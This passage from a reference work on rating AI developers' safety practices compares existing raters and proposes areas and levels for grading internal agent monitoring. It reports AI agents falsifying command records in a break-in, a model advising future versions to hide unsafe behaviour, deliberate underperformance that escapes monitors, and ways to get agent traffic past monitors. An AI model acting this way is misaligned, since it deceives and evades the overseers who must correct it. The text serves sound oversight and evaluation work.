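The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. OpenAI scored 33%, G42 24%, Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. A company that adopted the highest-scoring commitments from any company on each criterion would score 54%.

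That figure shows that companies could write much better frameworks now, since somebody has already written each part. It also shows how demanding the criteria are, since even the best existing parts combined earn little more than half marks. The researchers drew the criteria from industries such as nuclear power and aviation, which have had decades to develop their methods.

The gap varies by subject, which is useful for setting levels. For risk governance, the combined best is 75% and the median is 20%, probably because companies can borrow practices from other industries but mostly haven't. Seven of the twelve scored zero for internal audit, for instance. A low mark for governance therefore suggests that a company has ignored known practice. For risk analysis, the combined best is only 39%, so a low mark may mean that nobody in the industry has a good method yet.

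SaferAI acknowledges that, because these marks are for promises, it may underrate a company that does good work but writes little down, or overrate one that doesn't keep its word. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual document describing a model and its tests, although it had promised in its framework to share evaluation results. SaferAI also grades whether a process exists rather than how good it is, so a company can earn marks for setting a danger threshold that is too high to catch anything.

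The study used Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which the company replaced in February 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute, SaferAI updated its public ratings in July 2026. The Institute also graded the newer documents in its own Safety Frameworks category, using SaferAI's indicators and drawing on its evidence. The Institute's reviewers put Google DeepMind slightly ahead of Meta, whereas SaferAI's study had Meta ahead by one percentage point. Companies had revised their frameworks between the two assessments, so the change could come from the documents or the graders.

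### AI Lab Watch, Stanford's index and ratings of models

AI Lab Watch, a website by Zach Stein-Perlman, adds technical detail about how companies try to prevent catastrophes. It covers more than frameworks, and gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The Institute still uses its list of published safety research. But Stein-Perlman last updated the site in September 2025, and a rating that old is weak evidence about a frontier developer today.

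The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, measures how much companies disclose about their models. Its October 2023 and May 2024 editions give a baseline for the industry. Scoring disclosure separately from safety practice is useful because if a secretive developer with excellent safety work got a low score, readers would know that the score reflected its secrecy. In the AI Safety Index, secrecy also lowers the grade for safety practice.

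Percentages from different raters can't be compared. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence gave Google DeepMind 75% for its published safety policies while the company was still preparing its policy on scaling up capabilities responsibly. SaferAI later gave the company 20% for a framework it had published. SaferAI asked for much more than the Centre had, so the lower score probably doesn't mean the company had become worse at writing policies.

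Some newer ratings grade only models, not the organisations that develop them. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index of how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes a tracker with 17 benchmarks launched by the security company Gray Swan. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in text, which compromised it 2.3% of the time. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash was among the worst for cheating on tasks, at 62.8%. Although the tests and models differ, both results come from one developer, and it would be hard to combine them into a single judgement of how well that developer works.

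### Objections from companies and critics

The Future of Life Institute says the main limitation of its ratings is that companies control what they disclose, which makes it hard to tell poor practice from poor transparency. It also has to assume that official reports are true. It cannot grade how well a company protects its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because companies rarely reveal this. It may undervalue things that produce little public evidence, such as safety culture.

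The four companies that didn't answer the survey have the four lowest overall scores. Careless companies may be less likely to answer surveys, or not answering may have lowered their scores. Public evidence isn't enough to tell which. Answering is also one of the 37 indicators, so refusing counts directly against a company. A rater with a right to see companies' records would mostly avoid this problem.

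NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* reports that Mistral, which came last, told AFP the framework isn't suited to how it develops AI. Mistral releases models that users can download and modify. Its objection is fair for some indicators, because a company can do little to stop people retraining a model that they run on their own computers. But a company that releases its models openly can still test for dangerous capabilities and protect whistleblowers. Mistral had also promised, under the Seoul commitments, to publish a safety framework, and it hadn't done so when SaferAI did its study. Its F in that domain therefore reflects a standard it had accepted.

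A broader objection is that the Institute campaigns on the subject it grades. The Future of Life Institute's *Wrapping up 2025*, a newsletter for more than 70,000 subscribers, presented the Index alongside news of AI legislation and the results of a contest called "Keep the Future Human". One of the Index's indicators is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A developer could run excellent tests and still lose marks because it considers a prohibition unwise. Some reviewers also have strong public views. David Krueger called companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous" in a statement that the Institute published with the grades.

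This objection is reasonable, but it explains little of the ranking. The six policy positions would decide about a tenth of the overall grade if reviewers weighted indicators evenly within each domain. The top four companies also keep their order when the domains containing those positions are left out. The bigger worry is probably the discretion of the reviewers, who are outside experts rather than Future of Life Institute staff. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral had all sought defence work, but by the Institute's own account the reviewers explicitly weighed such work only for Anthropic.

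SaferAI has a different conflict of interest, because it helped write the framework of G42, which came third in its study. SaferAI discloses this and publishes its reasoning, so readers can check G42's marks, but a rater that also advises companies will always face questions about whether that work affects its ratings.

### Whether the grades change anything

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives several reasons to expect public grades to change behaviour. When one company makes a commitment, its competitors can't easily claim that the commitment is impractical. Companies care about their reputation with recruits and regulators, and a detailed assessment shows them what to fix. Investors and lawmakers can also use the results.

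All of this is plausible. The best example in the Index is Meta, whose score rose from 1.10 to 1.32 between December 2025 and July 2026 after it published a more detailed framework. But Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI all published or updated frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and the European Union approached, and those deadlines are a simpler explanation for the changes than a D grade from a non-profit.

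The other seven companies in both editions scored lower in July, though three of them only slightly. The average for all eight fell from 1.56 to 1.39. Part of the drop may come from changes to the Index. The Institute added a reviewer and two indicators, on serious incidents and military work, and these indicators can lower a company's score more than they can raise it.

Against the raters' advice, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. This was the most important change in company policy, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) suggests that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have put a durable alternative in place. Anthropic's grade for its safety framework nevertheless rose from C+ to B-. Reviewers praised the framework's detail,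 but one said that the company's retreat had undermined frameworks in general. A single letter grade can't convey both opinions, so a busy reader would see only an improvement.

Anthropic's reason, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, was that some commitments make sense only if competitors match them, because a company that acts alone may fall behind. A bad grade does little to counter that argument, because falling behind would hurt a company much more. But the policy also commits Anthropic to match a competitor's safeguards if they work better and cost about the same. A rating that identified those safeguards in each area would give staff specific measures to demand.

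The clearest direct response to the Index so far is that companies answer its survey. Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, announced answers from five companies as a win for transparency. Five companies also answered in 2026, but xAI, which had taken part before, did not. Answering a survey doesn't show that a company has changed how its engineers work. Better evidence of the Index's influence would be a company following a specific recommendation, such as the one that OpenAI assess models before broad internal use. OpenAI has tightened its internal controls since July, but the break-in at Hugging Face is enough to explain that without the Index.

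## Dividing the safety work into areas and defining the levels

A grade is easiest for a company to act on when it covers one team's work. Few of the AI Safety Index's domains match a team inside a developer, so a rater of safety engineering would have to define its own areas. It would then have to write down what its staff must see before they assign an area a given level.

### What makes a good area

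Someone at the developer should be responsible for the area, so that a low grade can go to a person with staff and a budget and the rater knows whom to interview. *Lessons from CDER’s Quality Management Maturity Pilot Programs* (Maguire, Fisher and colleagues, 2023) reports that when the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tried out grades for drug factories, company leaders could best answer some questions and factory staff others. The FDA concluded that it should group topics by who needed to be present.

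If a rater asks who is responsible for containing test environments and nobody knows, the rater should keep that area in the rating and report that nobody knew. Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, warn that some risks can go uncovered when a company doesn't clearly assign responsibilities.

The work should also leave records, such as alert logs and test results, so that the rater can check what staff say. Safety culture is important but leaves few records, which makes it hard to rate as an area. Britain's rail regulator, the Office of Rail and Road (ORR), had trouble with a culture criterion in its Risk Management Maturity Model (RM3), a five-level scale for railway companies' safety management. According to ORR's *The Risk Management Maturity Model* (2019), assessors seldom used the criterion in earlier editions because its scope was limited.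 The 2019 edition describes typical beliefs and behaviour at every level of the other 25 criteria, and assessors now use the culture criterion only to bring together what they find under those criteria.

A rater should be able to explain in a sentence or two how failure in an area leads to harm. If nobody monitors an internal agent, for example, it can spend days attacking another company before anyone stops it. Signing a voluntary code has no such direct connection to harm, though it may belong in a wider rating of responsible conduct.

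Finally, areas should overlap as little as possible. In the FDA's first trials, topics such as risk management and continual improvement came up in several areas, and Maguire and colleagues warn that counting a topic more than once makes scores less accurate. The FDA later redesigned its areas, but some overlap may remain. *An Update on CDER's Quality Management Maturity Program* (Twum, 2026) lists the scores of nine factories that the FDA assessed in five new areas in 2024. On a five-point scale, a factory's best and worst areas typically differed by about half a point and never by more than 1.3, while the best and worst factories differed by at least 1.7 points in every area.

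Factories may score similarly across areas because well-run ones are good at everything, or because an assessor who is impressed by a factory marks it up in every area. Nine factories are too few to tell which explanation is right. If AI developers' grades followed the same pattern, a board would learn little more from seven area grades than from one overall grade.

### Division by risk, component or function

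One option is to divide the work by the harm it should prevent. Brundage and colleagues propose four categories of risk for audits: intentional misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, information security failures, and harms that emerge from people's interaction with AI, such as emotional dependence. They found that these categories covered all of the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database except those that didn't involve frontier AI or did little harm.

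This is a good way to check that a rating covers everything important, but it is a poor basis for dividing the work into areas. A low grade for unintended behaviour could be the fault of the people who trained the model, built the test environment, ran the monitor or answered the alert. A board would have to investigate further to find out whom to help.

Brundage and colleagues also divide a company into three components: its digital systems, its computing hardware and its governance. They want auditors to use all three as "lenses" on the whole company, but don't suggest grading each one. The hardware lens is useful because a company that can't account for its computing power may be running things it doesn't know about. The components would be too broad to use as areas, since governance alone would include release decisions, incident response and safety culture.

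The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, audits countries' oversight of aviation rather than individual airlines, and divides these audits by function. According to the software company Aviatize, there are eight audit areas, including personnel licensing, aircraft operations, airworthiness, accident investigation, air navigation and aerodromes. Each area is a recognisable job with its own experts. ICAO counts its auditors by area, from 14 for accident investigation to 29 for air navigation (ICAO, 2025), though one person may count in several.

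According to ICAO's *Frequently Asked Questions about USOAP*, the audit also assesses whether a country has effectively and consistently implemented eight "critical elements" of safety oversight. ICAO therefore assesses each country both by area and by element. A rater of AI developers could likewise treat anything that matters in every area as a separate element to assess.

For AI developers, the closest thing to a division by function comes from Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*. They recommend that outside evaluators start with three areas:

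- internal agent monitoring, including how much activity the monitors cover, how accurate they are, and what happens after an alert
- the security controls and permissions that limit what internal agents can do
- model alignment, including what training rewards, how models behave in use, and whether today's methods will work on more capable models

The group chose these areas because they are central to the risks of using AI inside a company, seem feasible to assess soon, and are hard to examine without the kind of access employees have. Those are good reasons to start there, but the areas don't cover all the safety work. For instance, the paper does not cover the protection of model weights.

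The areas also overlap. To look for misaligned behaviour in models already in use, the group suggests examining agent transcripts, classifiers, monitors that read models' reasoning, flagged cases and incident logs. Its list of evidence for internal monitoring includes all five, with the same descriptions. This overlap wouldn't matter in a single evaluation report, but a rater scoring each area separately could count the same bad monitor against a developer twice.

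Even a clear division by function can mislead a rater because, as Brundage and colleagues point out, safe components can form an unsafe whole. For example, a containment team might accept a weak barrier because monitors will catch any escape, while the monitoring team exempts the same tests because they are contained. Both teams could follow their own rules and still leave the tests with a weak barrier and no monitoring. The rater would need to ask each team what it expects of the others and check whether the others know this.

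### An illustrative division into seven areas

The division below is an example devised for this reference, and no rater uses it. It divides the work mostly by function, because a developer is likely to have people and records for each function.

| Area | Work it covers | Records to examine | How failure leads to harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability evaluation | Measuring what a model can do, or help people do, in fields such as hacking and biology | Test plans, raw results, release decisions | The developer doesn't realise that a model needs stronger safeguards |
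| Alignment assessment | Looking for tendencies such as deception or cheating, during and after training | Tests of versions saved during training, reviews of training tasks | Staff trust a model that has learned to deceive them |
| Containment of training and test environments | Limiting what models can reach while they train or take tests | Network rules, escape tests, permission changes | A model under test attacks outside systems |
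| Monitoring of internal agents | Checking agents' actions and alerting staff | Lists of monitored runs, alert logs, tests of monitors | An agent does damage for days before anyone notices |
| Security of weights and infrastructure | Controlling access to models, code and computers | Access logs, attack exercises, records of computer use | A thief runs the model without its safeguards |
| Deployment safeguards | Preventing misuse and dangerous actions by released products | Tests of filters, suspended accounts, changes to limits | A customer uses the model in an attack |
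| Incident response | Stopping, investigating and repairing failures | Timelines, drills, lists of repairs | A small failure grows or happens again |

The boundaries between areas need written rules. Alignment assessment covers tests of the model, while monitoring covers detecting misbehaviour during everyday internal work. This division removes the overlap in the list by Charnock and colleagues. An alert belongs to monitoring until someone decides whether it is real. By this rule, OpenAI staff made a monitoring error when they let the tests continue on 27 June, and the decision to resume testing on 5 July belongs to incident response.

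Agent permissions are harder to assign to one area. If an agent steals a password during a test, that is a containment failure. But developers also use agents for ordinary programming, and Anthropic reports that only some of its internal agents run in sandboxes (sealed-off environments). Permissions for these everyday agents fit best under security of infrastructure, because the team that sets them probably also controls what employees can access. Raters could reasonably choose another area, as long as they make the same choice for every developer.

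The division leaves out Brundage and colleagues' fourth risk category, which covers harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots. Assessing these takes different expertise, and California's and New York's frontier AI laws don't cover them. A rater that mainly serves parents or schools should probably add an area for these harms.

Using seven areas is also a compromise. ORR has 26 criteria, which give a railway company plenty of detail but take a lot of work to assess, so it offers heritage railways a much shorter set. Smaller AI developers might also need a shorter set. With too few areas, important differences disappear, as they did when the NRC cut SALP from seven areas to four. In Twum's figures, one factory scored a perfect 5 for continual improvement and 3.3 for risk management, but 4.2 for the area containing both.

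### Who can stop the work

In every area, someone may need to stop something, such as a release, a test or an agent. A rater could treat the authority to do so as an eighth area. Directors would then see at once from a low grade that safety staff lacked that authority.

There are precedents for a separate grade. The rubric of Alaga and colleagues has a criterion called empowerment, which covers whether the people who carry out a company's safety framework have enough resources and autonomy. This includes whether they are protected from colleagues with competing interests, such as the product team. The FDA has an area for employee engagement and empowerment, which includes whether staff feel able to raise problems and start changes.

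That area had the highest average in the FDA's 2024 assessments, at about 4.1 out of 5. The factories may have treated their staff well, but it's also easier to sound empowered in an interview than to prove that a risk management system works. A separate area for authority at an AI developer would invite the same kind of general answer, even though authority usually depends on the decision. An engineer who can end a small test without asking anyone may have no say over a training run that costs millions of dollars.

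It therefore makes more sense to examine authority within each area, where the rater can ask who last stopped something and what happened to them. An area where nobody can stop the work should stay at a low level, however good its technology. The rater could then publish the seven findings on authority side by side, as ORR does with culture, so that any pattern across the company stays visible.

The area grades don't cover the decision to train or release a model, which belongs to executives and draws on every area. A chief executive could therefore overrule all seven teams without affecting any team's grade. The rater should describe how the executives made their latest such decision next to the findings on authority. Grading these decisions separately would be difficult because a developer may make only a few in a cycle.

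### How other raters write their levels

RM3's levels are ad hoc, managed, standardised, predictable and excellence. ORR adapted them from the software industry's Capability Maturity Model. Crossrail Learning Legacy's *Using the RM3 process at Crossrail to develop maturity and safety* describes them more plainly: at level 1 people react to problems differently each time, at level 2 local teams manage them with little coordination, and at level 3 everyone manages them the same way. Levels 4 and 5 add prediction and continual improvement.

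ORR wrote the 2019 edition with a board that included Network Rail, Transport for London and other companies it regulates. They described each criterion at each level. The FDA wrote five answers for each question that its assessors ask. One example from each scheme shows the difference:

| Level | RM3: health and safety policy | FDA: using risk management in decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Out of date, or staff haven't received it | Decisions ignore risk |
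| 2 | Up to date, but local managers apply it differently | Decisions consider risk inconsistently |
| 3 | Managers apply it consistently and staff help to revise it | Decisions about commercial manufacturing systematically consider risk |
| 4 | It agrees with the company's other policies, and reviews lead to improvements | The same is true at every stage of a product's life |
| 5 | The company uses it to push itself towards the performance of the best | The company has "optimized" such decisions at every stage |

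The lower levels are more useful because an assessor can check whether a policy is out of date, or find two managers who apply it differently. But the people running a factory at level 4 on the FDA's scale would struggle to know what they must change to have "optimized" its decisions. RM3's policy criterion has a more basic mistake. Almost the same sentence about checking new suppliers appears at both the fourth and fifth levels, so an assessor who sees the practice can't use it to choose between them.

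ORR's instructions to assessors are often better than its level descriptions. ORR tells assessors to consider whether their evidence is consistent, plentiful, good and recent. For example, a poor result for document control at one small depot may be weak evidence about thirty larger ones. When evidence points to several levels, ORR recommends the most common level for the criterion. It tells organisations never to combine the criteria into an overall level. ORR considers RM3 a way to structure discussions rather than a compliance tool, and doesn't require railways to use it. A rater whose grades affect insurance or sales would need more precise wording, because companies would dispute ambiguous phrases.

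The FDA's plan to rate drug factories began as a response to drug shortages. Of the drugs that ran short between 2013 and 2017, 62% did so at least partly because of quality or manufacturing faults, according to FDA's *CDER’s Quality Management Maturity (QMM) Program* (2023). Buyers didn't reward factories for being more reliable than the law required, and the FDA hoped a rating would change that.

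Between October 2020 and March 2022, two contractors ran separate pilots, each with its own questions and areas. One covered seven US factories that make finished medicines. Staff graded their own factories on 24 questions, then discussed the unclear answers with assessors. The other covered eight foreign factories that make active ingredients, where assessors asked 66 questions without a self-assessment. At least two assessors graded each factory and settled their differences by consensus. Participants estimated that they spent about 100 hours on the process.

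Maguire and colleagues acknowledge several problems. Complicated level descriptions left too much to the assessors' opinion. Some questions asked several things at once, and others didn't apply to every factory. The assessors sometimes abandoned the planned questions or missed an obvious follow-up. The name also confused people. Some took "maturity" to mean the age of the factory, and others thought the ratings described the quality of its drugs.

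The FDA's 2024 assessments each lasted five days and used a team of three and a standard set of questions. Most took place at least partly on site. An answer needed supporting evidence to earn full credit. The results suggest that such levels can add to what ordinary inspections show. Companies needed a clean inspection record to take part, according to RAPS's *QMM participants scored well on commitment to quality, lower on advanced manufacturing*, yet two of the nine factories averaged less than 3 out of 5.

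Assessors still scored some questions inconsistently, and the FDA simplified the wording again. The FDA was still testing the scheme in 2026, more than five years after the first pilot began. A rater of AI developers can't wait that long, so it will have to publish imperfect levels and correct them as it uses them.

Alaga and colleagues wrote their rubric for safety frameworks, the same documents that SaferAI grades. It has seven criteria, each graded on the same six-level scale from A to F, and 21 indicators to guide the grader. They favor grading by criterion because grading every indicator takes too long and a single overall grade hides too much.

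The grades depend on how fully the framework meets the criterion, how much it could improve, and whether the effort matches the stakes. A B framework "mostly" satisfies a criterion and has "minor" areas for improvement, while a C framework satisfies the criterion's core aspects and has "notable" areas for improvement. This general wording saves a great deal of work and lets the same grades cover very different subjects. But two experts could agree on every fact about a framework and still disagree about whether its faults are minor or notable. Alaga and colleagues acknowledge that the grades may be hard to tell apart, that scores might be inconsistent, and that a company may not learn from its grade what to do next.

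### A five-level scale for monitoring internal agents

The scale below, also an invented example, is meant to avoid these problems by naming things a rater can observe. Its three columns follow the division Charnock and colleagues use for monitoring.

| Level | Coverage | Detection | Response to alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: Absent | No monitor runs on internal agents, or the developer can't show that one does | There are no criteria for what should raise an alert | Nobody has the job of receiving alerts |
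| 1: Documented | A current policy names the person responsible and lists the activity that monitors must cover | The policy describes the behaviour that should raise an alert | The policy names who reviews alerts and who can stop an agent |
| 2: In use | Monitors run on every kind of activity in which agents could do serious harm, including tests. The rater confirms this with its own sample of runs | Logs contain alerts from throughout the cycle, and staff can explain a sample of them | Staff review serious alerts within the policy's time limit. Someone on every shift can stop an agent and knows how |
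| 3: Tested | The developer has tried to get agents' activity past the monitors, for example by relabelling it | The developer has planted misbehaviour, some of it disguised, and recorded what the monitors missed and how many false alarms they raised | In unannounced drills, by day and night, staff stopped the agent before it could have done serious harm |
| 4: Independently tested and corrected | Outside testers have chosen their own ways around the monitors | Outside testers have chosen what misbehaviour to plant | Outside testers have followed their planted alerts through to a decision |

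To reach a level, the developer must meet all three conditions for that level and for every lower level. ORR's method of taking the most common level would be too generous here, because an agent needs only one unmonitored route. At level 3, the developer must also keep agents away from any work affected by a serious fault until it has fixed the fault. Without this requirement, it could reach level 3 with a monitor that catches almost nothing, as long as it recorded that result. At level 4, it must have fixed the serious faults the outsiders found, and the outsiders must have repeated the failed tests to confirm the fixes.

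The coverage condition doesn't set a percentage because a rater learns more by listing the kinds of activity and asking what an agent could reach in each. As Charnock and colleagues note, a high figure for one kind of activity can hide gaps in another. OpenAI reported that its monitoring missed less than 0.1% of traffic, yet its monitors of models' reasoning did not run on the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in. A rater that asked only for 99% coverage could have passed OpenAI.

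The tests at level 3 come from faults that METR found at Anthropic in March 2026. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the company's monitoring. This monitoring covered only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and changing a single setting removed the label. It also missed the activity of subagents, the helpers that an agent launches to do part of its work. Simple tricks reliably got past the monitors, even when their instructions warned about the attack.

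Records can also be incomplete or false. In the Hugging Face incident, about 10% of the agents' activity was probably missing from the transcripts, and in roughly 7% of the transcripts that investigators reviewed, agents had used techniques to falsify the record of their commands. A careful rater would therefore compare some transcripts with logs that the agents couldn't alter.

The scale has no pass mark for detection either, because the result depends heavily on the test. In METR's research, letting monitors read an agent's reasoning raised the average catch rate from 52% to 80%. Anthropic found that its training monitors reliably caught about 90% of known ways to cheat. In a test that Anthropic considers unrealistically hard, a model repeatedly rewrote the cheats after seeing the monitor's reasoning, and around 40% of them fell below the level that counts as severe. A rater could set a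 fair pass mark only if it ran the same test at every developer.

Response to alerts is probably the least tested part. Anthropic has said it hasn't extensively evaluated the steps in which software summarises alerts and people review them. It also sometimes changes its filters without measuring how much misbehaviour they then miss. METR doesn't mention testing this stage in its account of its exercise, so even that exercise would not have met level 4.

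METR's findings also show how the scale can penalize honesty. Anthropic invited an outsider to attack its monitors, as a level 4 developer would. But if its subagents could do serious harm, the gap in coverage would have kept it at level 1 until it fixed the problem. A more secretive developer with the same gap might get level 2 from a rater that took a poor sample. To avoid this, the rater should grade the monitoring as it stands at the end of the cycle and give developers time to repair what they find. It should also look hardest where nobody has tested.

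### Choices that change what a level means

Levels can measure whether a practice exists or whether it works. Existence is easier to agree on, which is partly why SaferAI's criteria and most RM3 levels focus on it. But a consistent, well-documented process can still fail. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic's automated alignment evaluations found no severe misalignment in a model known as Hacker-Opus, although the model showed a strong tendency to join a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack.

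Levels 1 and 2 of the invented scale concern whether safety work exists, and levels 3 and 4 concern whether it is effective. This works fairly well for monitoring, because a tester can plant misbehaviour and know what the monitoring should find. It would work less well for alignment assessment, because nobody knows for certain what a model's tendencies are, and models increasingly recognize when they are being tested. During part of the training of OpenAI's o3, the rate at which its outputs mentioned being tested rose from 2% to over 20%. Level 3 for alignment might have to mean that the developer has tested its methods on models deliberately trained to misbehave, which is weaker evidence.

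A rater must also decide whether to compare developers with each other or with a fixed standard. With so few frontier developers, a relative scale could give top marks to one whose safety work is poor but better than the others'. Alaga and colleagues use a fixed standard in their credibility criterion, which concerns whether a framework would keep risk acceptable. They note that the ideal framework might forbid training frontier models until someone can formally verify that they are safe. That may be correct, but if every developer gets an F, the grades can't help a customer choose a developer or a monitoring team decide what to fix first.

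Fixed levels, with lower levels that developers can reach, seem the better choice, as long as nobody mistakes the top level for proof of safety. Comparisons can go elsewhere in the report. The FDA proposed showing each factory how it compared with similar ones, without naming the others.

The standard may also need to rise as models become more capable. ORR moved some practices to different levels in 2019 and admitted that this would make it harder to track progress from earlier assessments. The NRC had the same difficulty with SALP. Writing conditions that refer to the developer's current models can limit the problem. If planted misbehaviour must come from the most capable model in internal use, the wording can stay the same for years while the test gets harder.

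A developer's grade could then fall even though its staff had changed nothing, and this would be correct. For example, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is substantially better than GPT-5.6 at completing tasks without written reasoning. When told to, it can also deliberately do badly on tests in ways that escape monitors designed to catch this. A monitor that reads reasoning could be good enough for the older model and inadequate for the newer one. When the rater does have to rewrite a level, it could grade the same evidence under both versions for one cycle to show readers how much of the change in grade came from the wording.

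Developers will also learn to satisfy the criteria on paper. ORR tells assessors that how a system works in practice generally matters more than how documents describe it, and contrasts "work as imagined" with "work as done". The FDA's experience shows why this is hard to enforce. Factories found it helpful to get examples of suitable documents in advance, and the FDA saw a benefit in sending the questions early so that the right staff could attend. A developer could use the same advance notice to tidy up its files.

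Conditions that require an event are harder to fake than conditions that require a document. A developer can write a policy on stopping agents in an afternoon, but passing an unannounced drill requires a night-shift engineer to stop one. A developer could still plant only easy misbehaviour in its own tests, or avoid the coverage condition by deciding that some of its software doesn't count as an agent. The rater, not the developer, should therefore define what counts as an agent, and should ask to see the runs that the developer left out.

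## Gathering the evidence

If a rater asks which internal agents ran without monitoring, a developer may well answer that none did. The rater could check that answer against a blog post, an internal policy, logs or an engineer's account, or try to get an agent past the monitors. Some of these checks would provide much stronger evidence than others if the result were reassuring.

### What each kind of evidence can prove

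Published documents prove little beyond what a company has told the public, but they can still expose weak reasoning. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examines Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on the danger of AI systems automating AI research. METR thought the report didn't adequately support its conclusion.

Internal documents show what managers have told staff to do, or what staff have told managers. For its review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR received existing internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees. The existing documents probably deserve more trust than the written answers, because staff wrote them for colleagues rather than for a reviewer. A rater should therefore ask for files as they stand and check when they were last edited.

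Records of work, such as alert logs and agent transcripts, can prove that something happened. A developer would have to falsify many of them to mislead a rater who chooses which ones to read. But agents can now tamper with records too, as some did during the attack on Hugging Face. For this reason, METR argued in October 2026 that developers should treat the tools that record agents' activity as security-critical infrastructure.

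There are also far more records than anyone can read. The three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack used AI agents for much of their analysis. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' work often left out important details or was wrong or too confident, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). People can avoid this problem by reading a small random sample themselves, though it will miss rare events.

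Interviews are weaker evidence than records of what happened, but they can reveal things nobody recorded, such as a habit of ignoring one noisy alert. They are poorly suited to measurement. METR criticized the February report partly because Anthropic had relied on a staff survey, when earlier METR research had shown that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

A later METR study of Anthropic shows that two kinds of evidence can give very different results. In informal polls and interviews, staff using the company's most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. Over roughly the past year, scores on Anthropic's capability index had risen about 1.9 times as fast as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Both figures could be right, since an engineer who writes code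 12 times as fast may spend the time saved waiting for experiments. But a rater who had only the polls would have formed a much more dramatic impression of the speedup.

A rater who observes work can establish that staff are able to follow a procedure, at least while someone is watching. An observer also sees the steps that people forget to mention. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators inside a company can notice omissions by comparing the information it gives them with what they see in practice. People tend to behave better in front of an inspector, but they probably can't keep it up for months, so a long stay is better than a short visit.

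Tests run by the rater are the best proof that something is broken, because they can find flaws that a policy document would not reveal. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to attack OpenAI's internal monitoring between 21 July and 11 August 2026. They found several new vulnerabilities, including one that could have let agents take hundreds of actions without being monitored, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

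A passed test proves only that certain attacks failed at a certain time, so the researchers would have learned less if the monitors had caught everything. The researchers assessed the system as it stood on 21 July, while OpenAI was already expanding it. Testing a monitor also cannot explain why on-call staff let a suspicious run continue, so someone has to ask them.

### Evidence for two areas

For incident response, the rater should start with the developer's list of incidents. That list contains only what staff noticed and took seriously, so the rater should also sample alerts that staff closed without further action. A rater who read only OpenAI's incident files, for example, might have missed the alert that staff let pass on 27 June.

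Even that sample leaves out failures that never raised an alert. Charnock and colleagues note that some of the incidents in Anthropic's security tests initially went undetected. The rater could look for such cases by searching network logs for connections that a test should not have made and checking whether anyone responded.

A grade for incident response would also need interviews and an unannounced drill. If the rater asks on-call staff separately who can stop a run, different answers would reveal a problem, but identical answers might only mean that everyone had read the manual. A drill shows what people do, but somebody senior has to approve it and may warn colleagues. Stopping a fake agent in a drill also costs the company much less than stopping an important training run.

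Alignment assessment depends more on training records. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues that tests of the finished model will not be enough to detect "scheming", in which a model covertly pursues aims its developer didn't intend. The organisation wants outsiders to examine the later stages of training as well, including intermediate versions of the model, the training tasks, the rewards, and the developer's response to warning signs.

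UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that, during the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI found that the model had begun leaving instructions for its future versions, advising them to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. An evaluator who saw only the finished model might miss this behaviour if it stopped before the final tests, or if it occurred only when the model did not detect that it was being tested.

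Apollo's current work at OpenAI covers four claims, which between them call for most kinds of evidence:

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What that evidence could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Training did not reward models for subverting safeguards | Training tasks, rewards and transcripts | Rewards for subtler behaviour that nobody recognised as subversion |
| Strong tests do not elicit subversion | The rater's own tests | A model that recognises the tests |
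| Models have not attempted subversion during internal use | Logs of agents' activity and flagged cases | Attempts that the monitors missed or the agents erased |
| Monitors could detect the reasoning behind subversion | Planted cases, and tests of how much a model can do without writing out its reasoning | Abilities that the tests didn't draw out |

Watching people work would add little here. Interviews would help mainly when staff had seen a warning sign and decided it was harmless, because the rater would want to know how they decided.

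### Sampling agent deployments

Suppose a developer claims to monitor every internal agent deployment, meaning every time a person or program sets an agent to work. The rater draws 60 deployments at random and finds that a monitor was running on every one. If a share *p* of all deployments were unmonitored, the chance of drawing 60 monitored ones would be (1 − *p*)⁶⁰. Setting that chance at 5% gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/60), which is about 4.9%.

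The rater can therefore be 95% confident that at most about 4.9% of deployments were unmonitored. If the true share were higher, a sample with so few unmonitored deployments would occur less than 5% of the time.

This is a fairly weak result. A developer with 10,000 deployments could have more than 480 unmonitored ones and still be within the bound. The rater would need 299 clean draws to lower the bound to 1%, and almost 3,000 to lower it to 0.1%, the share of traffic that OpenAI reported missing. A single unmonitored deployment among the 60 would disprove the claim that there were none and raise the bound to about 7.7%.

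The calculation also treats every deployment as equally important. If security tests made up 1% of deployments, the 60 draws would have a 55% chance of including none. A rater should therefore sample separately from each kind of activity where agents could do serious harm.

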